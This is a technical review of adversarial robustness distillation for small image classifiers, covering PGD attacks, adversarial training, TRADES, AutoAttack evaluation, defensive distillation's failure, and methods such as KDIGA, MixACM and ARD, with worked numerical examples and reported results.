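# Adversarial robustness distillation: training small robust networks on a robust teacher's soft labels

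## Background: adversarial training, soft labels and how robustness is measured

Adversarial distillation is a family of methods for training small image classifiers that stay accurate when an attacker tampers with their input. It combines two older techniques, adversarial training and knowledge distillation. Adversarial training makes a neural network more robust by training it on tampered images. In knowledge distillation, a student network (S), usually a small one, learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher network (T) that already performs well. In most adversarial distillation methods, the teacher is a large, adversarially trained network, and the student trains on tampered images with the teacher's probabilities as its targets.

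*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that phones and web servers without graphics processors need small networks. Adversarial training works best on large networks, so the practical motive for distillation is to make small ones robust too.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. An adversarial example is an image x' that is very close to x but that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers make "very close" precise by choosing a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows.

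A colour image has three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and may shift any or all of these numbers up or down by at most ε = 8/255, or eight of the original brightness levels (some papers round this to 0.031). The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single number, so the permitted images fill a box of half-width ε around the original image x, known as the l-infinity ball.

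Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has searched the ball around each image for an adversarial example. A failed search does not prove that none exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and somewhat larger images. Three networks appear repeatedly in these experiments. WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and ten times the standard width, has about 46 million parameters and is usually a teacher. ResNet-18 has about 11 million and serves as either teacher or student. MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, has about 2.3 million and is the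 typical small student. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the WideResNet needs 70 times as many multiply-add operations as MobileNetV2.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the loss falls. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels so that the loss rises:

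1. Pick a random starting point x' inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of x'. The loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
4. Clip any value that has left the ball, or the range of valid pixels, back to the nearest permitted value. Return to step 2.

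In one line, with f for the network, y for the correct class, L for the loss and Π for the clipping:

x' ← Π[ x' + η · sign(∇L(f(x'), y)) ]

PGD-20 means twenty rounds of this, and the number of rounds affects the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single large step, to 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and to 45.8% under twenty.

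### Adversarial training

The same paper states adversarial training as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in the ball around x of L(f(x'), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is an ordinary weight update on the attacked images. Each batch of training images first goes through a few steps of PGD (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues), and the network then trains on the results with the correct labels. Every attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that this typically makes training more than ten times slower than normal. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still call adversarial training a leading defence,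 but say that the computation required by the multi-step version limits its use on large datasets and deep networks.

Adversarial training works better with large networks because a robust classifier may need a far more complicated decision boundary. An ordinary classifier's boundary only has to separate the training points of different classes, while a robust classifier's boundary must also stay out of the whole box around each point. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny convolutional network. When trained against PGD, the smallest versions assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images. The loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew.

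The effect persists in networks of realistic size. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 of 56.8% for a 28-layer Wide ResNet and 53.3% for a variant of ResNet-18, each measured at its best point in training.

### The TRADES loss

A widely used variant of adversarial training is TRADES, from the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They split a network's errors under attack into two parts: images that it misclassifies even when clean, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. The loss has one term for each:

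CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x' of KL(f(x) || f(x'))

CE is cross-entropy with the correct label. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a target p and a prediction q, it is the sum over classes of p_i · log(p_i / q_i), and it is zero only when p and q are equal. The target in TRADES is the network's own output on the clean image, so the second term looks much like distillation.

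Raising the weight β (1/λ in the original notation) increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 88.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20. With β = 6, which has since become the usual setting, clean accuracy was 84.92% and accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.61%.

Papers order the arguments in the KL term differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote the loss for a general function L and noted that one can swap the two outputs, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked output first. The formulas here always put the target first.

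### Robust overfitting

Training for too long reduces robustness in adversarial training, though longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks during training, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the robust test accuracy of their Wide ResNet fell from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training. In their reproduction of TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

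Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks gives plain adversarial training most of the gains that TRADES and other refinements had seemed to add. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation as alternatives, but none on its own beat early stopping. Papers may therefore report robust accuracy at either the best checkpoint or the last one, and the two figures can differ by more than the gap between competing methods.

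### AutoAttack, and why its figures stand apart

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons PGD can also fail that are unrelated to robustness. The first is that a fixed step size suits some networks and not others. The second is that when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its answers.

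Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search on a different loss, a ratio of differences between raw scores, which rescaling does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

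An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results, including one for a defence that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. The middle column gives the robust accuracy under only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, which is the closest to ordinary PGD.

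| Network | Clean accuracy | Adaptive PGD alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.42% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 26.93% |

Subtracting a constant does not convert one kind of figure into the other. The gap is under one point for the first network in the table and over forty for the last, which ranks highest on one measure and lowest on the other. A student with 54% under PGD-20 may well be less robust than one with 51% under AutoAttack, so figures are comparable only for the same attack at the same ε. AutoAttack has become the standard measure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used as its testbed, lists an AutoAttack figure for each of more than 120 defences.

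### Knowledge distillation and temperature

A normal training label is hard, meaning that it names one class and gives every other class a probability of zero. A soft label is a full distribution over the classes, usually the output of another network, called the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the small probabilities in a soft label carry much of what the teacher has learned. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely to be mistaken for a carrot.

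Such probabilities are often so small that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the distribution with a temperature, written τ here because T is the teacher. A network's last layer produces a raw score z_i for each class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Take logits of 6, 2 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1 they give probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4 they give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The order is the same, but the second and third classes now count for something. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. The loss is commonly a weighted sum:

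α · τ² · KL(T_τ(x) || S_τ(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(S(x), y)

Hinton and colleagues wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of the teacher's output. That entropy does not depend on the student, so both forms give the same gradients for the student.

The factor τ² compensates for the shrinking of the soft-label term's gradient as the temperature rises. Let z_i be the student's logits and v_i the teacher's. Without the factor, the gradient with respect to z_i is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for class i, divided by τ. At high temperature, exp(z_i / τ) is close to 1 + z_i / τ, so with N classes and logits centred on zero, the difference in probabilities is roughly (z_i − v_i) / (Nτ). The gradient is therefore roughly (z_i − v_i) / (Nτ²), and without the correction, changing the temperature would also shift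 the balance between soft and hard labels.

In the paper's MNIST experiment, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained only on hard labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

### Defensive distillation

The first attempt to get robustness from soft labels ultimately failed. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature, used its soft labels to train a second network of the same architecture, and ran the second network at a temperature of 1. They called this defensive distillation. Neither network saw an adversarial example during training. In their tests, the success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89%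 to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked out why. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their copy of the MNIST experiment, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At a temperature of 1, such logits distort the original attack's choice of pixels and make the gradients of the final probabilities vanish. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before the softmax, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so the defence gave no protection against it. In a second paper that year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they attacked defensively distilled networks under three different distance measures and found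 adversarial examples for every image they tried. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that the defence had destroyed the gradients the attacks relied on without reducing the network's errors, a problem known as gradient masking.

Goldblum and colleagues later found, using PGD-20 attacks on CIFAR-10, that soft labels from a non-robust teacher did not by themselves make students robust. Their teacher was a normally trained ResNet-18 with 94.75% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. They distilled it at a temperature of 30 into another ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2. The students reached 94.92% and 93.53% accuracy on clean images, respectively, but both scored 0.0% under attack.

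## Does a student become robust by imitating a robust teacher on clean images alone?

Students can gain some robustness from the soft labels of an adversarially trained teacher, even when they never train on an attacked image, but the amount varies greatly from one teacher to another. Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave students no robustness. The method is attractive because an engineer could run adversarial training once, for the teacher, and then train any number of students with little more compute than ordinary training takes.

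Goldblum and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by training students to minimise KL(T_τ(x) || S_τ(x)) on clean images, without hard labels. The temperature τ was 30 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
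| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60% / 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 59.90% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

MobileNetV2 kept 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy when the teacher was a ResNet-18, but 12% when the teacher was a slightly more robust, adversarially trained WideResNet. The TRADES teacher was the most robust, yet its student was far less robust than the ResNet-18's student.

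One possible reason is that the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet learned roughly what it would have learned from hard labels. On clean images, it scored eight points higher than its teacher and nearly as high as a MobileNetV2 with an ordinary teacher. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) argue that this is to be expected because training pushes an accurate teacher's outputs towards the correct labels, leaving little else for a student to learn. A large network fits its training images more closely than a small one, which would make its soft labels on those images less informative.

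### Hard labels, temperature and augmentation

Giving hard labels a weight of just 5% removes most of the student's robustness. Goldblum and colleagues varied α, the weight on the soft-label term, for the ResNet-18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student. Lowering α from 1.00 to 0.99 cut robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36% and raised clean accuracy from 76.86% to 82.93%. At 0.95, robust accuracy was 9.65% and clean accuracy was 91.58%. At 0.50, robust accuracy was 2.73%. On CIFAR-100, where the student had failed even on clean images, an α of 0.95 raised clean accuracy to 75.94% but left robust accuracy at 0.02%.

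This fits a common explanation of adversarial examples, which is that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a little noise can reverse. Training on hard labels rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, while a robust teacher has learned to rely less on the fragile ones.

Temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every setting from 10 to 100. Data augmentation had a larger effect, raising robust accuracy from 32.05% without it to 38.21% with random flips and crops. Augmentation trains the student to match the teacher on more inputs. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher added only another 0.12 percentage points.

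### Is the transferred robustness real?

Defensive distillation also used a high temperature, and its apparent robustness came from vanishing gradients. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 students and an attacker who could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0. The students again looked fairly robust at the normal temperature of 1. When the attack used the training temperature of 30, which restores the gradients, accuracy fell sharply, to 20.89% for the student of a VGG-11, an older and simpler architecture, and 2.83% for the student of a ResNet-18. The teachers had scored 47.67% and 51.15% under PGD-20. Vaishnavi and colleagues concluded that plain distillation is not a feasible way to transfer robustness.

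Unlike the original, their version also trained the teachers at a temperature of 30. This probably matters, because a high temperature encourages very large logits, and a student that copies the teacher's outputs also copies their scale. Goldblum and colleagues trained their teachers by the standard recipes, which use no temperature. When they distilled a student at a temperature of 1, the temperature was the same in training and testing, and the student still scored 35.44%. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 38.21%.

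*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used the same clean-image method to distill a robust WideResNet-28-10 into two other WideResNets. Both students scored 0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the smaller one scored only 0.12% even under the weaker PGD-20 attack. These results confirm that wide teachers transfer robustness badly, but they do not test the ResNet-18 teacher that had worked. Goldblum and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, so their best clean-image result was measured only under PGD-20.

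### Why agreement at the training images is not enough

The distillation loss compares teacher and student only at the images in the training set, while an attacker chooses images between them. A classifier with one input number shows how much can go wrong there. Let the classifier predict "positive" when its logit is above zero, and take

- the teacher t(x) = x
- the student s(x) = x + 5 sin(πx)

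The sine is zero at every whole number, so if all the training points are whole numbers, the student matches the teacher on them and the distillation loss is zero. At x = 1 both logits are 1, which means a 73% probability of "positive". At x = 1.1 the teacher's logit is 1.1, but the student's is 1.1 − 1.55, or about −0.45, so the student predicts "negative". No shift smaller than 1 changes the teacher's prediction at x = 1, but a shift of about 0.07 to the right changes the student's.

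At x = 1, the teacher's slope is 1 and the student's is 1 − 5π, or about −14.7. The loss permits such a student but doesn't force training to produce one, so the outcome depends on the architecture, the teacher and the augmentation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs instead of one, so the two networks can differ in far more directions.

### Matching the input gradients

An obvious remedy is to make the slopes agree as well. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, proposed knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA. Its loss adds one term to ordinary distillation:

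λ_CE · CE(S(x), y) + λ_KL · τ² · KL(T_τ(x) || S_τ(x)) + λ_IGA · ‖∇CE(S(x), y) − ∇CE(T(x), y)‖₂

The gradients are with respect to the pixels of the clean image x, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. For each batch, the method computes both networks' outputs, backpropagates each cross-entropy to the pixels, and updates the student's weights to reduce the difference between the two gradients. In the one-dimensional example, with "positive" as the correct class, the gradient at x = 1 is −0.27 for the teacher and +3.96 for the student. The new term is therefore 4.22, although the distillation term is zero.

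Shao and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee. Their Proposition 1 states that if no perturbation up to some radius changes the teacher's prediction on any training image, the same holds for a KDIGA student, under two assumptions:

- **Perfect student.** The student's total loss is exactly zero on every training image.
- **Local linearity.** Both networks are exactly linear functions of the pixels throughout the region in which the teacher is robust.

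Zero loss means the student and teacher have equal outputs and, according to the proof, equal slopes. Two linear functions with the same value and slope at a point are the same function, so the student makes the same predictions as the teacher throughout the region.

The perfect-student assumption undermines this argument. With p_i and z_i again for the probability and logit of class i, and y_i for its hard label (1 or 0), the gradient of the cross-entropy is

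Σ_i (p_i − y_i) · ∇z_i

A total loss of zero requires zero cross-entropy, so p_i must equal y_i for every class. Every factor in the sum is then zero, both input gradients vanish, and the alignment term no longer constrains the student's slopes. The proof avoids this only by assuming that p and y differ, which contradicts its own assumption. Dropping the hard-label term removes the contradiction, but the proof is still incomplete for more than two classes. With ten classes, the alignment term fixes only one weighted sum of the ten logit gradients, so the individual gradients can still differ between teacher and student.

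Local linearity is also a strong assumption. If the student in the example is instead s(x) = x − 5 sin²(πx), it matches the teacher in both value and slope at every whole number, so KDIGA has nothing left to correct. Yet its logit at x = 1.2 is about −0.53. Its prediction at x = 1 survives shifts of up to about 0.14 in either direction, compared with 0.07 for the earlier student and 1 for the teacher.

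Proposition 2 drops both assumptions and bounds how far the two networks' losses can differ on an attacked image x' within a radius ε of x:

|CE(S(x'), y) − CE(T(x'), y)| ≤ γ_S + γ_T + CE(S(x), y) + CE(T(x), y) + ε · ‖∇CE(S(x), y) − ∇CE(T(x), y)‖

Here γ_S is the largest difference, anywhere in the ball, between the student's loss and its linear approximation around x, and γ_T is the same quantity for the teacher. The bound follows from writing each network's attacked loss as its clean loss, plus the change predicted by the linear approximation, plus an error, and then subtracting one network's expression from the other's.

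Shao and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for MobileNetV2 students of a WideResNet teacher trained with TRADES. The last column gives accuracy under PGD-20 on the whole test set, where the teacher scored 56.68%.

| Training method | γ_S at 8/255 | Gradient gap | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.69 | 4.10 | 91.82% | 0.00% |
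| Plain distillation | 10.29 | 1.96 | 92.56% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 4.91 | 0.59 | 93.03% | 17.81% |
| ARD, which attacks the student's inputs | 3.03 | 0.57 | 91.65% | 20.73% |

The ranking fits the theory, since students that are more linear and have smaller gradient gaps are more robust. But the bound is far too loose to guarantee robustness. A correct prediction is certain only while the cross-entropy is below about 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of one half, and for KDIGA γ_S alone is seven times that value. The table also measures the gradient gap as a Euclidean length. For an attacker who may change every pixel value by ε, the bound must use the sum of the absolute differences, which can be up to 55 times larger on a CIFAR image.

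At 8/255, KDIGA triples the robust accuracy of plain distillation without reducing clean accuracy, but the student still keeps less than a third of the teacher's robustness. At 2/255, KDIGA scores 44.49% against 24.63% for plain distillation. All the distilled students in this comparison were trained with equal weight on hard and soft labels, which Goldblum and colleagues had found very damaging, and Shao and colleagues note that ARD does much better without the hard-label term. Their claim that KDIGA performs comparably to ARD therefore holds only for this setting. Combining ARD with gradient alignment on clean images reached 25.85%, and a version that gives the teacher the attacked images too reached 27.50%. IGDM, a later method, also uses gradient information while training on attacked images.

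### Gradient matching on ImageNet

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Shao and colleagues used smaller radii and tested on 1,000 images. Their robust teacher was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255, or about 0.016. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a radius of 0.003, less than one brightness level, the teacher scored 59.4%. A ResNet-18 student scored 1.5% after plain distillation and 37.5% after KDIGA, but its clean accuracy was lower with KDIGA, at 54.2% compared with 66.3%.

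Some of this robustness holds up under AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 0.003, the KDIGA student scored 31.9% and the teacher 42.5%. At 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the student scored 3.9% and the teacher 30.0%. Matching the teacher's slopes at a point helps near that point, but the benefit fades as the perturbation grows.

One result suggests that the student does not simply inherit its teacher's robustness. Shao and colleagues also used ordinary vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, as teachers. One of them, DeiT-S/16, scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at 0.003, yet its KDIGA student scored 23.7%, so the student cannot have copied its robustness from the teacher. Part of the gain may come from smoother gradients in general, since earlier defences had improved robustness by penalising large input gradients, without a teacher.

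Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, had already matched input gradients with a different method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). IGAM trains a small extra network, the discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's gradients from the student's. The student trains to make the two indistinguishable, and a second loss term penalises the difference between them directly. The teacher can even be trained on a different dataset, as long as its last layer is then retrained on the student's dataset.

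A wide ResNet student with a teacher trained on MNIST digits reached 93.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy fell from 63.6% after 5 PGD steps to 56.9% after 10 and 43.5% after 20, while that of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture fell from 55.5% to 47.3% and then 45.9%. The student had fallen behind by 20 steps, and its accuracy was still dropping. The best student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher held up better, with 43.0% after 100 steps against 45.3% for adversarial training, but another variant fell from 58.8% after 5 steps to 18.7% after 100. Chan and colleagues did not test against AutoAttack, and PGD figures that drop this steeply are a poor substitute.

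Their CIFAR-100 experiments are also relevant to KDIGA. The student's accuracy under PGD-20 was 3.9% with direct gradient matching but no discriminator, 16.0% with the discriminator alone, and 21.7% with the full method.

### Matching internal features

A network's internal layers carry far more numbers per image than its ten class probabilities, so they give the student more to imitate. Robust representation matching, the method that Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed after their distillation experiment, compares the layer just before the logits:

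λ · CE(S(x), y) + D(g_S(x), g_T(x))

Here g_S(x) and g_T(x) are that layer's outputs and D measures the difference in their direction. The weight λ is small, 0.005 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. All training images are clean. Feature matching gave 47.24% and 46.18% in the same Euclidean threat model where plain distillation had given 20.89% and 2.83%. At 8/255 in the usual threat model, a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 teacher scored 80.32% on clean images and 48.67% under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting attack that is the first of AutoAttack's four parts. Standard adversarial training gave 85.50% and 48.38%. The test did not include the other three parts.

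Awais and colleagues tested MixACM against the full AutoAttack, which gives it the strongest evidence of any clean-image method here. MixACM trains the student to match the teacher's features at several depths. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. MixACM takes the largest value in each channel, scales the list of these values to unit length, and penalises the squared distance between the student's list and the teacher's. It also uses soft labels and mixup, which replaces training images with weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. Training on these blends compares the student with the teacher at points between the original images, and avoids the computation needed to search for adversarial examples.

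With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 student reached 90.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.93% under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES gives the same architecture 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Without mixup, the student scored 47.38% under AutoAttack. Channel matching contributed most of the robustness. Used alone, it gave 48.38% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 0.21% for soft labels alone.

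Awais and colleagues also prove that a mixup loss bounds the adversarial loss, but only for two classes and under further conditions. The radius to which the bound applies depends on the data, and it is close to zero if any training image is nearly at right angles to the classifier's weights. The AutoAttack results support the method better than the theorem does.

Feature matching on clean images has also been used in certified training, which aims for robustness that a verifier can prove. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the teacher must be robust for this to work well, and that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the student did better with the teacher's features on clean images than with those on attacked images.

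### Training time and the limits of small students

Distilling on clean images is faster than adversarial training, but how much faster depends on the comparison. Goldblum and colleagues needed 5.13 hours on one graphics card to distil a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2 on clean images, and 41.09 hours to train MobileNetV2 adversarially. IGAM took 347 seconds per pass through the data, against 815 for adversarial training. Vaishnavi and colleagues report a 58-fold speed-up over standard adversarial training, but much of that comes from lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter schedule. Compared with adversarial training that used similar accelerations, their method was about 6 times faster, or 2.7 times faster when the teacher's training time is included.

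In most of these successes, the student is about as large as its teacher or larger. Awais and colleagues kept the WideResNet-28-10 teacher and tried progressively smaller students. In the names below, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. Accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 against PGD-20 attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Student | Size relative to teacher | Adversarial training | MixACM |
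|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 49.23% | 54.05% |
| WideResNet-16-10 | 47% | 47.55% | 48.09% |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 20% | 44.41% | 6.54% |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12% | 48.11% | 36.95% |
| WideResNet-28-1 | 1% | 48.27% | 8.67% |
| WideResNet-10-1 | 0.2% | 38.85% | 1.15% |

Even the 47% student loses its small lead over adversarial training under AutoAttack, scoring 43.64% against 44.51%, though its clean accuracy is six points higher. MixACM mostly collapses in smaller students, and sooner in shallow ones. Adversarial training is barely affected until the student is both shallow and narrow.

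Vaishnavi and colleagues saw the same pattern. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached 47.54% in the Euclidean threat model, a ResNet-18 40.56% and a VGG-11 only 23.74%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, AlexNet, an early and simple network, scored 51.72% with a ResNet-50 teacher and 75.24% with ordinary adversarial training. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that a simple student cannot easily learn the features a complex teacher uses. Clean-image methods therefore work worst with a large teacher and a small student, which is where distillation is most wanted. Li, Liu and colleagues also aim at compact students, but they include adversarial examples in the student's training in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026).

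## Adversarially robust distillation: the teacher's clean prediction as the student's target under attack

Distillation on clean images does not prevent a student from making errors on inputs between the training images. Goldblum and colleagues therefore proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains the student on an adversarial example x' to match the teacher's output on the clean image x.

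### The loss and the training loop

ARD chooses the student's weights to minimise the average of this loss over the training set:

α · τ² · KL(T_τ(x) || S_τ(x')) + (1 − α) · CE(S_τ(x), y)

Here x' is the image in the ball around x that maximises CE(S(x'), y), the student's cross-entropy with the correct label. The attack does not use the teacher. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments set α = 1, which removes the second term, so training then uses the hard labels only to generate the attack.

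Goldblum and colleagues put the student's output first in the KL term, but they describe the teacher's clean output as the ground truth, which makes it the target. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which builds on ARD to train networks with provable robustness, puts the teacher's output first in its distillation loss.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and run ten steps of PGD against the current student, with a random start, a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255.
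2. Fetch the teacher's soft labels for the clean images.
3. Compute the student's outputs on the attacked images, and on the clean ones too if α is below 1.
4. Update the student's weights. The teacher's weights never change.

Training lasts 200 passes through the data, and the learning rate drops tenfold after 100 and again after 150. The temperatures are the same as in the clean-image experiments.

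Because the targets depend only on clean images, an engineer can run the teacher in advance, store its logits and then train without it. This can save a lot of computation when the teacher is much larger than the student. With random crops and flips, each version of an image needs its own target. If crops shift an image by up to four pixels in each direction, as is common for CIFAR, there are 81 crops and two orientations, or 162 versions per image. Storing ten logits per version for 50,000 training images takes 81 million numbers, or about 320 megabytes.

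The attack exposes the errors that clean-image distillation misses. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the clean distillation loss was zero even though the student's prediction at x = 1.1 differed from the teacher's. If the attacker can move x by 0.1, ARD compares the student's output at 1.1 with the teacher's output at 1, which gives a loss of about 0.24.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried four changes to the method, none of which improved robustness:

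- Adding a KL term for clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robust accuracy.
- Adding cross-entropy with the hard label on attacked images reduced robust accuracy.
- Attacking the student by maximising the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.
- Giving the teacher the attacked image lowered both accuracies, and it also rules out storing the logits.

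These findings may depend on the rest of the training method. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) got better results than ARD with RSLAD, a method that includes both a clean-image KL term and an attack that maximizes the KL divergence.

### One update in numbers

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and both the temperature and α are 1. The teacher's output on the clean image is T(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The student's output on the attacked image is S(x') = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the attack has succeeded. The loss is

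KL(T(x) || S(x')) = 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.21

The gradient with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target probability:

S(x') − T(x) = (−0.3, 0.3, 0)

Standard adversarial training uses the hard label (1, 0, 0) instead. The loss is then −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and the gradient is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1).

Training changes the logits indirectly, through the weights, but subtracting each gradient from the logits shows the effect. The student's output becomes (0.53, 0.37, 0.10) with the soft label and (0.65, 0.27, 0.08) with the hard one. Both updates correct the prediction, and the hard label has the larger effect.

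The effects of the two targets differ more as training goes on. Once the student's output reaches (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the soft-label gradient is zero. If the student overshoots to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the gradient becomes (0.2, −0.15, −0.05), and the update lowers the logit of the correct class. With a hard label, the gradient at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and no finite logits bring it to zero. Hard labels therefore push the student towards complete certainty at the worst point the attack finds near every training image, even ambiguous ones. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, argue that such overconfident targets cause robust overfitting.

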